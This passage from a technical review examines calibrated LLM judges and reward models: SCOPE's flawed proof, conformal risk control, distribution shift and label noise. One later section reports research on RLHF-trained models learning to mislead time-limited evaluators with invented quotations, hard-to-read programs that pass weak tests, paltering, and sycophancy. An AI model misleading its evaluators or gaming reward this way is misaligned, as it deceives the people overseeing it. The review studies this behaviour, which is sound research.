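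For GPT-4-turbo on the AlpacaEval dataset, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 to 10 percentage points. The chance that a correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 64% to 72%. An ablation suggests that most of the improvement came from averaging over varied prompts. When random labels replaced the human choices in the examples, the gap was 11 points and the chance was 71%. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, random labels again closed most of the gap but hardly improved the ordering of verdicts.

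#### Escalation and results

To save money, the method starts with a cheap judge and passes a pair to a stronger one only when the cheap judge abstains. It calibrates each judge on the pairs on which all earlier judges abstained. With three judges, each has at most a δ/3 probability of exceeding an error rate of α on the pairs it accepts, so the probability that any of them does is at most δ. If none does, the overall error rate on accepted pairs is also at most α, because it is a weighted average of the three judges' rates.

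This argument has a gap. The first judge's threshold depends partly on the labels of pairs that then go to the second judge, so the second judge's error count is not exactly binomial. Separate calibration data for each judge would fix this.

Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo in that order, with δ = 0.1 and about 400 to 500 calibration pairs. They repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits. The comparison method used GPT-4-turbo alone and required only an observed calibration error below the target.

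| Dataset | Permitted error | Escalation: pairs accepted | Escalation: splits within target | GPT-4-turbo without upper bound: pairs accepted | GPT-4-turbo without upper bound: splits within target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 10% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 15% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Auto-J | 20% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 42.9% | 56.5% |

Tuning to the observed error rate misses the target about half the time. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-turbo gave only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts. Without abstention, it agreed with people on 78% of the pairs.

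Jung and colleagues report that agreement on new Chatbot Arena pairs averaged 85.8%, barely above the 85% target. This is hard to reconcile with the method's stated settings, under which agreement should have averaged about 90%. GPT-3.5-turbo gave 59% of the accepted verdicts, which corresponds to about 186 of the 500 calibration pairs. To pass at its share of δ, it could be wrong on at most 18 of these, or just under 10%. The other two judges had fewer pairs and therefore stricter limits.

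The judges tended to abstain on pairs where people disagreed. In a sample of Chatbot Arena pairs with three to five new annotations each, annotators agreed with the majority 90% of the time on accepted pairs and 82% on the others. The bound therefore applies to the easier comparisons. On TL;DR, where each pair has several annotations, the bound is on agreement with the majority, which is usually easier to predict than one person's choice.

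### SCOPE: a bound on average

A bound that holds for 90% of calibration sets has to leave a margin for unrepresentative ones. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) instead bounds the probability that a verdict is wrong given that the judge accepts it, where both the calibration set and the new pair are random. This guarantee is weaker, but it should let the judge accept more pairs.

Language-model judges often favor whichever response comes first. SCOPE therefore asks the judge about each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities that A is better. If the judge gives A a 90% chance when A comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%. The uncertainty score is the entropy of this average,

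s = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)],

which is 0.67 in this case, close to its maximum of 0.69 at p = 0.5. If the judge says 95% in both orders, the score is 0.20. The entropy only ranks the pairs by how far p is from 50%, so using that distance directly would lead to the same accepted pairs.

The calibration rule comes from LEC. Each accepted calibration pair adds 1 − α to a running sum if the verdict is wrong and subtracts α if it is right. The rule picks the loosest threshold at which the sum is at most −1. This is equivalent to

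number of errors ≤ α × (number accepted) − 1.

At α = 0.1, the rule cannot accept anything until it finds at least 10 accepted pairs without an error. With 100 accepted pairs, it allows 9 errors, while the binomial test with δ = 0.1 allows 5.

#### Results on the calibrated benchmarks

Badshah and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs without ties from each of three benchmarks (MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena). They used half of each set for calibration and the other half for testing. With a target error of 10%, the average error over 1,000 random splits was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all four judges on all three benchmarks. When calibration and test pairs came from different benchmarks, error reached 20%.

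The share of pairs the judges accepted depended heavily on the benchmark, ranging from 59% to 98% on RewardBench and from 43% to 58% on Chatbot Arena. The researchers also ran Trust or Escalate on MT-Bench.

| Judge on MT-Bench | SCOPE: pairs accepted | SCOPE: average error | Trust or Escalate: pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 9.7% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
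| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 9.9% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 9.8% | 17.1% |

The methods in this comparison differ in more than their calibration rules. Badshah and colleagues ran Trust or Escalate on each judge separately, without escalation, and measured confidence by the size of the majority among five simulated annotators. That majority can only be 3, 4 or 5, and in practice the method could accept only unanimous pairs. At 500 accepted pairs, SCOPE's rule allows 49 errors and the binomial test about 40. This difference is unlikely to explain acceptance rates of 50% and 20%. SCOPE's finer confidence score probably explains most of the gap.

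The same applies to the paper's comparison with a "naïve" threshold, which is tuned to the observed error without any correction. For the smallest judge, SCOPE accepted 2.4 times as many MT-Bench pairs as the naïve method, but the naïve method used the judge's probability from only one ordering of the two responses. If both used the same score, a rule without the −1 would accept at least as many pairs as SCOPE.

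### The error in SCOPE's proof

Let S = 1 when the judge accepts a pair and E = 1 when its verdict is wrong. The proof uses the linearized loss L = S × (E − α). If the expected loss on a new pair is zero or less, the accepted-error rate is at most α. Badshah and colleagues state in their Equation 13 that the expected loss on the new pair equals the expected average loss over all n + 1 pairs, with each loss evaluated at the calibrated threshold. The n calibration losses sum to at most −1 by construction, and the new pair can add at most 1 − α, so the average is negative.

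The equation is false. It requires a threshold that stays the same when the new pair trades places with a calibration pair, but SCOPE computes the threshold from the n calibration pairs alone, so a trade can change it. The justification given is that the threshold doesn't depend on the order of the calibration pairs, which is true but not sufficient. The rule selects a threshold at which the calibration errors happen to be few, without using the new pair. The new pair's expected loss can therefore be higher, just as a model's error on new data can be higher than on its training data. The proof in LEC uses the same invalid step.

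A counterexample shows that the theorem itself fails. Suppose 20% of a judge's verdicts are wrong, independently of its uncertainty score, and the target is 10%. With at least 10 calibration pairs, there is a 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% chance that the 10 least uncertain verdicts are all correct. The sum at that threshold is then −1, so the rule accepts some pairs. Because errors are independent of the score, the accepted-error rate is exactly 20% at any threshold, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 10%.

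However large the calibration set, the rule abstains on everything in at least 84% of draws. This is because the running sum is a random walk that falls by 0.1 with probability 0.8 and rises by 0.9 with probability 0.2, so its chance of ever reaching −1 is about 16%. In the remaining draws, the rule accepts pairs at the 20% error rate, but usually only a tiny share of them if the calibration set is large.

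### Conformal risk control and monotone losses

SCOPE and LEC both appeal to conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from missed labels to other bounded losses. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never increases as a parameter θ grows. The method picks the smallest θ for which

(sum of the n calibration losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new example is then at most α. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) gives a short proof that shows where each condition is used. The proof defines a second parameter, θ*, as the smallest value at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples is at most α. The new example plays the same role as the others in this definition, so its expected loss at θ* is at most α. The method itself assumes the worst possible loss, 1, for the new example, so its θ is at least as large as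 θ*. A larger θ never increases the loss, so the new example's expected loss at θ is also at most α. Only this last step needs monotonicity, and SCOPE's proof lacks a substitute for it.

For a judge that may abstain, let θ be the strictness of the threshold for accepting a pair, and let the loss be 1 when the judge accepts a pair and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Raising θ can only remove losses, so conformal risk control applies. It bounds the probability that the judge accepts a pair and judges it wrongly. This probability is the miss rate of a method that answers "both" whenever the judge abstains, so the guarantee is the same as the set guarantee and has the weakness already described.

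The accepted-error rate is the probability that a verdict is both accepted and wrong, divided by the acceptance rate. The linearized loss accounts for the division by subtracting α for each accepted pair. This loss isn't monotone in the threshold, because a stricter threshold lowers the loss from 1 − α to 0 when it excludes a wrong verdict, but raises it from −α to 0 when it excludes a correct one. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, state that the finite-sample theorem therefore doesn't cover LEC's loss. They use a rule that also checks all stricter thresholds, and claim control of the error rate only as the calibration set grows without limit.

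### Guarantees without monotonicity

Aldirawi and colleagues treat the problem as a search over m candidate thresholds. In the known counterexample to conformal risk control, every threshold except the safest has an expected loss above α, and the observed losses at different thresholds are independent. With enough thresholds, an unsafe one will look safe by chance and the method will pick it. The number of calibration examples needed to prevent this grows with log m.

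For independent examples and any loss between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected loss exceeds α by at most

√(log(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n log(2m))),

provided the safest threshold has an expected loss of at most α. With 1,000 calibration examples and 100 thresholds, this is 0.056. They also show that some losses produce an excess of the same order, √(log m / n), so no general theorem for this rule can do much better.

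To obtain a guarantee at α, a team would run the method at α minus this excess. Adding α to SCOPE's loss puts it between 0 and 1. With 1,000 calibration pairs, the original losses would then have to sum to about −57 or less, instead of −1 or less. At α = 0.1, this takes more than 570 accepted pairs even if none is wrong. For all four judges in the MT-Bench experiment, the error rate typically reaches the 10% limit before that many pairs are accepted, so almost none would be accepted. The theorem also requires the safest threshold to meet the stricter limit. Abstaining on every pair doesn't meet it, because the loss is exactly α once α has been added.

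That penalty covers losses that vary arbitrarily from one threshold to the next. A judge's accepted pairs change gradually as the threshold moves, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) uses this kind of regularity. Its theorem measures the stability of the selection rule by how much the loss on an example rises when the threshold is computed without that example instead of with all n + 1. If β bounds the average rise, and the rule applied to all n + 1 examples keeps the expected loss at or below α − β, then the rule applied to n examples keeps it at or below α. For monotone losses, β is zero.

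For a classifier that may abstain, Angelopoulos proves that β is at most

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1).

Here K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one example is removed. K tends to be small when the error rate crosses α once and decisively as the threshold loosens, but it can be large when the error rate stays close to α over a long stretch of the ranking.

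In an ImageNet classification test with 1,000 calibration examples, the estimated β was 0.006, and accuracy on accepted images was slightly below the 90% target without a correction. If β were the same for a pairwise judge, SCOPE's rule would need a sum of −6, which would allow 44 errors in 500 accepted pairs instead of 49. However, the estimate of β comes from resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos has no proof that it is large enough.

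The corollary for accepted errors also needs a correction. As printed, it adds β to α, but β bounds an average over all examples, including the rejected ones. The error rate among accepted verdicts can therefore exceed α by up to β divided by the acceptance rate. With β = 0.006, this is 1.2 percentage points when the judge accepts half the pairs and 6 points when it accepts a tenth. For the judge with the uninformative score, β shrinks toward zero as the calibration set grows because the rule accepts almost nothing, but 20% of the accepted verdicts are still wrong.

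*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) controls a different quantity, which lets it give a finite-sample guarantee from exchangeability alone. For a batch of new examples, its method keeps the expected share of accepted verdicts that are wrong at or below α, counting the share as zero if it accepts nothing. The method gives each new example an e-value, a nonnegative number whose product with the unknown loss has expectation at most 1. A testing procedure then accepts the examples whose e-values are large enough.

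This expected share can be much lower than the probability that an accepted verdict is wrong. Bai and Jin describe that probability as hard to control in finite samples without a model. If a method accepts nothing in 84% of draws and 20% of its accepted verdicts are wrong in each of the rest, the expected share is only about 3%, but the probability that an accepted verdict is wrong is 20%. The two quantities are nearly equal for large batches in which the method reliably accepts many examples.

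### Why SCOPE's measured errors stay near the target

In most of SCOPE's experiments, the uncertainty score is informative and the judge accepts hundreds of calibration pairs. The error rate then rises past 10% at a fairly definite point in the ranking, and a single pair has little influence on the threshold. At the chosen threshold, the observed calibration error should be close to 10% minus 1/k, where k is the number of accepted calibration pairs. For Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, k is about 246, so the predicted calibration error is 9.6%, and the measured test error was 9.7%. For Llama-3.1-70B, both figures are 9.8%. The search for a favorable threshold thus had very little effect on average in these cases, though the proof doesn't establish this.

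Even when the average error is near the target, many calibration sets can produce thresholds with errors above it. Badshah and colleagues report that Skywork-Critic, a judge fine-tuned for comparisons, had an average error of 9.8% on MT-Bench, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points across splits. If the distribution is roughly symmetric, almost half the splits had an error above the 10% target. Some of this spread is noise from the finite test sets, but a valid guarantee in expectation would also allow errors to vary this way. A team that needs its own threshold to keep the error below the target has to use a bound like the one in Trust or Escalate.

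The experiments provide the least evidence where the proof's error would matter most. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the labels 58% of the time, and its uncertainty score barely separated right verdicts from wrong ones. SCOPE accepted 2.3% of pairs with an average error of 5.2%, but this average may understate the error rate among accepted verdicts. The averages seem to count a split as having zero error when the judge accepts nothing, since the paper's label-noise experiment lists errors of 0.000 next to acceptance rates of 0.000. Under that convention, the uninformative judge in the counterexample would show an average error of about 3%, although one in five of its accepted verdicts is wrong. A test of the theorem's claim would divide the number of wrong accepted verdicts across all splits by the total number accepted.

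## Covariate shift and changes in how raters judge

SCOPE's error rate on accepted judgments reached 20% when Badshah and colleagues calibrated its threshold on one benchmark and tested it on another. The target was again 10%, and the results are averaged over 500 random splits.

| Judge | RewardBench to Chatbot Arena: acceptance rate | RewardBench to Chatbot Arena: accepted-error rate | Chatbot Arena to RewardBench: acceptance rate | Chatbot Arena to RewardBench: accepted-error rate |
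|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1% | 14.9% | 44.2% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88.4% | 18.7% | 59.8% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.7% | 20.3% | 71.3% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.5% | 17.1% | 61.8% | 5.3% |

RewardBench is easier than Chatbot Arena for all four judges, so thresholds calibrated on RewardBench were too loose for Chatbot Arena. Thresholds from Chatbot Arena were too strict for RewardBench, and the judges accepted 15 to 32 percentage points fewer RewardBench pairs than they did with thresholds calibrated on RewardBench itself. Thresholds from MT-Bench were also too strict for RewardBench, with errors as low as 3.5%.

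Qwen2.5-32B was the best judge on RewardBench but did worst when thresholds calibrated there were applied to Chatbot Arena. Without abstaining, it is wrong on only 10.6% of RewardBench pairs, so its threshold lets it judge almost everything. On Chatbot Arena it then abstained on only 2% of pairs, and its error was close to the 20.8% it would have had without a threshold. Qwen2.5-7B is wrong on 19% of RewardBench pairs, so it needed a stricter threshold, which gave it some protection against errors on Chatbot Arena, the harder benchmark.

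A failure like this may occur because the new pairs are harder for the judge or because the people who labeled them used different standards. Calibration data can in principle correct for the first cause but not the second.

### Covariate shift and its two premises

Let P be the distribution of the calibration examples and Q the distribution of the test examples. Each example has an input X, which is a prompt with one or two responses, and a human label Y. The change from P to Q is a covariate shift if the inputs change in frequency and two premises hold:

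1. The distribution of the label given the input stays the same, so Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X). If raters would have chosen response A in a certain pair 70% of the time during calibration, they still would.
2. The distributions overlap, meaning that every input that can occur under Q can also occur under P.

If both premises hold, old labels are enough to compute averages under the new distribution. Afrin and Shihab (2026) state in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that the average of any loss under Q equals its average under P once each example's loss is multiplied by the density ratio w(X) = Q(X)/P(X). Overlap keeps this ratio finite. The first premise ensures that an input has the same expected loss under both distributions, so only the input frequencies need correcting.

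Suppose a reward model's intervals miss 4% of the grades on summaries and 34% on code. If summaries make up 80% of the calibration distribution and code makes up the rest, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 34% = 10%. If users later send 80% code, the miss rate rises to 28%, even though raters judge the same way as before. The density ratio is 0.25 for summaries and 4 for code, and weighting the calibration examples by these ratios gives the correct miss rate of 28%.

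Conditional shift is a change in the distribution of the label given the same input. *CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) measures it by κ, the average over new inputs of the total variation distance between the old and new label distributions. For a pairwise judgment, this distance is the absolute change in the probability that a rater picks A. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, such as the prediction set missing the label. Even with an exact density ratio, conditional shift can therefore raise the miss rate by up to κ. If the probability of picking A changes by 15 percentage points on every pair, a 90% guarantee becomes a 75% guarantee.

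#### The role of the recorded input

Whether a change counts as a covariate shift depends on what X includes. The transfer results for Qwen2.5-32B show this if X is only the judge's uncertainty score. Of its most confident verdicts, which pass the stricter threshold from MT-Bench, 3.5% are wrong on RewardBench and 9.0% on Chatbot Arena. Subtracting these from the verdicts that pass the RewardBench threshold leaves a less confident group, of which about 24% are wrong on RewardBench and 32% on Chatbot Arena.

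Chatbot Arena has a larger share of the less confident pairs. Reweighting the two RewardBench groups to match this share raises the predicted error from 9.8% to about 13%, well below the observed 20.3%. This rough calculation uses only two groups, but it suggests that verdicts with similar scores are wrong more often on Chatbot Arena than on RewardBench. Density ratios based on the score alone would probably not have corrected the threshold.

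If X is the full text of each pair, both causes remain possible. Chatbot Arena's prompts may be harder in ways that the score doesn't reflect, or its users may have different preferences from the people who labeled RewardBench. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't have both groups judge the same pairs.

### The same raters see new prompts

If the raters and their instructions stay the same, new prompts come closest to a pure covariate shift. Even then, the way raters grade a given answer can change. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of behavioral research in which people construct preferences on the spot from contextual cues. If a rater grades an average answer more harshly after a run of excellent ones, a change in the mix of answers also changes the grades of individual answers.

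A reward model may be less accurate on new prompts because it is worse at predicting stable judgments there, so a drop in accuracy is not evidence of conditional shift. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model on comparisons of English summaries, then translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% in English, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both. Translated responses also made the model more overconfident. The effect of changed responses matters for RLHF, where optimization changes the responses while the prompts can stay the same.

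The translation experiment assumes the first premise instead of testing it, because each translated pair keeps the verdict that people gave on the English original. The experiment also violates overlap, since an English-only calibration set contains no French examples that a team could weight more heavily.

Formal overlap is a weak requirement, because a rare kind of prompt can satisfy it and still be missing from the calibration set. The identity above then still holds for the distributions, but it is of little use with the available data.

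### New raters or guidelines for the same answers

When a new rater pool judges the same answers, or raters judge them under a new guideline, the inputs do not change. The density ratio is 1 everywhere, so weighting does not change the calibration set, and all of the change is conditional shift.

The choice of raters can change the labels even when the prompts stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers from data used for RLHF and recomputed the labels. The majority verdict on whether the content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

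If the label is the majority verdict, it flips on 18.6% of prompts, so κ is 0.186. Prediction sets calibrated to 90% coverage on the old labels are then guaranteed to cover only 71.4% of the new ones. Their actual coverage depends on which verdicts flipped, since a flip doesn't affect coverage when the set contains both verdicts.

The shift in ratings would be just as serious. In the earlier example with 99 graded responses, the interval extended 1.4 points above and below the predicted grade on a scale from 0 to 10. If the residuals are normally distributed and a new pool of raters grades every response 1.3 points higher, equivalent to 13 points out of 100, coverage falls from 90% to about 55%. Ordinary staff turnover may change the labels less than deliberately removing the least consistent raters does, but a guideline that redefines harm could change them more.

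Recording who judged each pair can turn some of these changes into covariate shifts. Suppose crowd workers choose A for a given pair 70% of the time and specialists choose it 40% of the time. If specialists provide 10% of the calibration verdicts and 50% of the new ones, the overall probability of A falls from 67% to 55%. If X is only the pair, this is a conditional shift. If X also includes the type of rater, each type judges as before and only the frequencies change, with density ratios of about 0.56 for crowd workers and 5 for specialists. This works only for types of rater who are already in the calibration set. If the rater pool or guideline is entirely new, including it in X makes the second premise fail instead of the first.

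### Questions beyond the raters' competence

Suppose raters can't tell which of two mathematical proofs is correct and choose at random. Their verdicts on each pair follow a stable 50:50 distribution, so there is no shift, and a conformal set covers those verdicts at its usual rate. But a developer who wants to know which proof is correct needs correctness labels, and the calibration set contains only a noisy version of them.

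Random noise of this kind tends to make conformal methods conservative. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier on one annotator's labels, which differed from the majority label of about 50 annotators on 5% of images. The sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time, above the 90% target. The wrong labels fit the classifier's predictions poorly, which raised the threshold and enlarged the sets.

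#### Random flips in SCOPE's calibration labels

Badshah and colleagues studied the same question for pairwise judgments. They randomly flipped 5% to 20% of SCOPE's calibration labels and measured errors against the original labels. The results for Llama-3.1-70B on Chatbot Arena are typical.

| Calibration labels flipped | Acceptance rate | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.4% | 10.0% |
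| 5% | 33.1% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| 15% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A short calculation explains these numbers. If a judge is wrong on a share e of the accepted pairs and a share f of the labels flip at random, the calibration data show an error rate of

e(1 − f) + (1 − e)f = e + f(1 − 2e).

The observed error rate is higher than the true rate e for any judge that is right more than half the time. With f = 5%, the observed rate stays at 10% only if the true rate is about 5.6%. Across all judges and benchmarks, the measured error rates were between 4.6% and 5.6%. With f = 10%, even a perfect judge would appear to be wrong on 10% of pairs, so SCOPE accepts anything only when the calibration sample happens to contain few errors.

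Badshah and colleagues conclude that SCOPE doesn't silently exceed its error target when labels are realistically imperfect. Their experiment supports this for label flips that are independent of the judge's mistakes, but real raters often make mistakes for reasons that also mislead the judge.

#### Errors that raters and judge share

Among accepted pairs, the rater and the judge can disagree in two ways: only the judge is wrong, or only the rater is. The observed error rate is the sum of these two shares. The judge's true error rate is the share where only the judge is wrong plus the share where both are. The first share appears in both sums, so the true rate is higher than the observed rate exactly when

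share where both are wrong > share where only the rater is wrong.

With random flips at rate f, the two sides are ef and (1 − e)f, so the inequality fails whenever the judge is right more than half the time. Random flips therefore make the method cautious. Suppose instead that raters and judge both tend to favor long, confident answers. Out of 100 accepted pairs, both are wrong on 12, only the judge on 5 and only the rater on 4. The judge is wrong on 17 pairs, but only the 9 where judge and rater disagree appear as errors in the calibration data, and SCOPE's rule allows 9 errors at a 10% target.

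Shared errors also raise the acceptance rate, because the judge appears more accurate than it is. Reward models are especially prone to these errors because they are trained on ratings from the same kind of rater who supplies the calibration labels. Shared errors also bias the intervals around reward scores. If both the raters and the model give long answers an extra point, the residuals are small and the interval is narrow but centered a point too high.

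Einbinder and colleagues found that coverage can also fall in classification. When they changed labels of the rarest classes to the most common one, coverage of the correct labels dropped below the target. They also prove that for any noise that changes some labels, there is a nonconformity score for which calibrating on the noisy labels lowers coverage of the correct ones. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) corrects the threshold when the noise level is known, but its method assumes that, given the correct label, the noisy label doesn't depend on the input. This assumption fails when particular features of an answer mislead raters.

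A more general correction makes no assumption about which labels are wrong. If the noise changes the joint distribution of inputs and labels by at most ε in total variation, coverage of the correct label is at least 1 − α − ε. A team can keep the original guarantee by calibrating at a miss rate of α − ε. (Einbinder and colleagues print this as α + ε, which would make the sets smaller.) When the correct answer is a matter of fact, ε is the raters' error rate. At α = 0.1, a 10% error rate reduces the calibration miss rate to zero, so the sets must include every possible label.

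### Persuasive answers that are wrong

Raters may approve an answer because it is convincing, whether or not it is correct. This can happen more often without conditional shift, if raters respond to a given text as they did before but the policy produces more texts that mislead them. Collecting fresh ratings on the new responses restores coverage of the ratings, but it doesn't make the ratings track quality any better.

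Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguished three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time accepts it, and the reward used in training. They trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Evaluators had 3 minutes to check each answer or 10 minutes to check each program. Answer keys and full test suites determined whether the output was correct.

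| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

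Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong doesn't affect the comparison. In their feedback, evaluators pointed to invented quotations and statistics, and to programs that were hard to read but passed the few tests an evaluator had written.

Coverage of a rating can therefore guarantee little about correctness. Suppose a set has 90% coverage of evaluators' verdicts on whether an output is correct. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, the bound above guarantees that the set contains the right verdict at least 49% of the time before training and 42% afterward. Recalibrating on new labels from the same evaluators would keep coverage of their verdicts at 90% but would not raise the 42% guarantee.

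#### Flaws in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems with that paper's training setup. In the question-answering task, the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the stories. The reward could therefore favor only arguments that sounded right, and the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

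Using the original setup, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the finding that reward rose but accuracy did not. They then switched to a newer model whose context window could fit the full stories, gave the stories to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They tested only the Chatbot Arena reward model and did not repeat the human study.

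In a reply printed with a second version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say that truncation is common in popular training software. They also say they withheld the stories from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate raters with no time to check a long source. The finding that human evaluators approved more of the wrong answers after training remains valid. But the reward in this experiment contained almost no information about correctness, so we can infer little from the effect sizes about RLHF with adequate information. The experiment is most relevant to questions that raters really can't check.

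#### Later evidence

The critics themselves consider the general risk plausible, and other studies support it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model's responses before and after RLHF, using simulated marketplace conversations and other benchmarks. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top evaluator rating, which the researchers describe as a 48% increase. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common in the marketplace benchmark, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). The study didn't test whether raters failed to notice the misleading language, so it doesn't replace the human experiment.

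Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study one way rater bias reaches the policy. Sycophancy here means endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. They prove that optimizing a reward r with a KL penalty of weight β makes sycophancy more common on a prompt exactly when the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy is higher for responses that endorse the belief than for those that correct it. A reward model learns such a gap if raters systematically favor agreement.

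Suppose 30% of the reference policy's responses endorse a false belief, the rest correct it, and every endorsing response scores half a point more than every correcting one. After optimization, 54% of responses endorse the belief at β = 0.5, and more than 98% do at β = 0.1. If the reference policy's responses almost never endorse the belief, moderate optimization has little effect because there are few such responses to reweight. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favor of agreement were common and that behavior drifted in every configuration they tried.

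The raters' bias in this analysis is constant, so κ is zero. A conformal set calibrated on ratings of the new responses would cover those ratings at the promised rate, including the high ratings that raters give responses for agreeing with something false.

### The limit without a stable label distribution

Under covariate shift, unlabeled examples from the new distribution are useful because they show how often each kind of input now occurs, but they contain no information about how people would label those inputs. Shihab and Afrin prove how much this limitation matters when the label distribution can change freely.

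Suppose a method has labeled calibration pairs and any number of unlabeled new pairs, and it must have 90% coverage whatever the new label distribution is. Consider two possible worlds with the same calibration data and the same new pairs. In the first, raters now choose A in every pair, and in the second they choose B in every pair. Nothing the method can observe differs between the two worlds, so it returns sets with the same distribution in both. Then:

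- Coverage in the first world requires the set to contain A with probability at least 0.9.
- Coverage in the second world requires it to contain B with probability at least 0.9.
- The average number of verdicts in the set is the sum of these two probabilities, so it is at least 1.8.

At least 80% of the sets must therefore contain both verdicts. A method that ignores its data can do equally well by returning both verdicts 80% of the time, only A 10% of the time and only B 10% of the time. For whole-number grades from 1 to 5, the same argument gives an average of at least 4.5 grades per set. Better reward models and more calibration labels don't change these figures.

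The two worlds are extreme, and a team may reasonably rule them out. If it assumes κ is at most 4%, it can calibrate at a miss rate of 6% and keep 90% coverage, provided the density ratio is correct. The 90% guarantee then depends on the 4% bound, which must come from knowledge of the raters and their instructions. Unlabeled data can't confirm the bound, because the same inputs are compatible with every value of κ.

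Methods that detect unfamiliar inputs don't avoid this limit, because even a perfect detector wouldn't flag a change when a new rater pool judges the same answers. Detection can also be imperfect when the inputs do change. LeVine and colleagues computed −log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) from the reward scores of the two responses and used it to distinguish translated responses from English ones. Its ranking accuracy was 73%, where guessing gives 50%. One reason it wasn't higher may be that the measure depends on the level of both scores, which Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined for each prompt.

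### What a labeled audit can measure

The most direct audit is to draw a random sample from the new distribution, have the current raters label it, and count how many labels fall inside the prediction sets. This audit assumes neither premise of covariate shift. With 200 labels and true coverage of 90%, the standard deviation of the measured coverage is about 2 percentage points, so a fall to 80% would usually be obvious. The result applies only to the distribution and raters at the time of the audit.

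The overall coverage figure is not enough to explain why coverage fell. Shihab and Afrin use a model in which only the proportions of groups fixed in advance, such as task types, change between old and new examples. They test it by comparing how often the judge is right on old and new examples within each group. If the confidence intervals for a group's two rates are separated by a gap d, and the group makes up a share s of the new examples, the departure from the model is at least s × d/2.

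Suppose a judge is right on 176 of 200 old coding pairs and 140 of 200 new ones, and coding makes up 40% of new traffic. The 95% interval for accuracy on the old pairs starts at 82.7%, and the interval for the new pairs ends at 76.3%. The gap between them is 6.4 points, so the bound is 1.3 points, although the judge's observed accuracy fell by 18 points. In the researchers' experiments, the bound was above zero for only 16 of 336 transfers between tasks, so a bound of zero is not evidence that the model holds.

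A positive bound still doesn't establish conditional shift, because the coding prompts may have become harder. The team could test for it more cleanly by having the new raters judge the old responses under the new guideline. Because the inputs are identical, any difference beyond chance comes from the judging. Comparing verdicts pair by pair is better than comparing averages, because changes in opposite directions can cancel. If the share of verdicts for A rises by 20 points on half the pairs and falls by 20 points on the other half, the overall share stays the same, but κ is 20 points. Measuring κ itself requires several verdicts on each pair from both the old and the new raters, because raters from the same pool also disagree.

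When an audit finds a change, its labels may be more useful for recalibration than for proving that the old calibration failed. Similarly, Afrin and Shihab found that refitting judges' stated probabilities on as few as 16 labels from the new task was more useful than their test for calibration failure.

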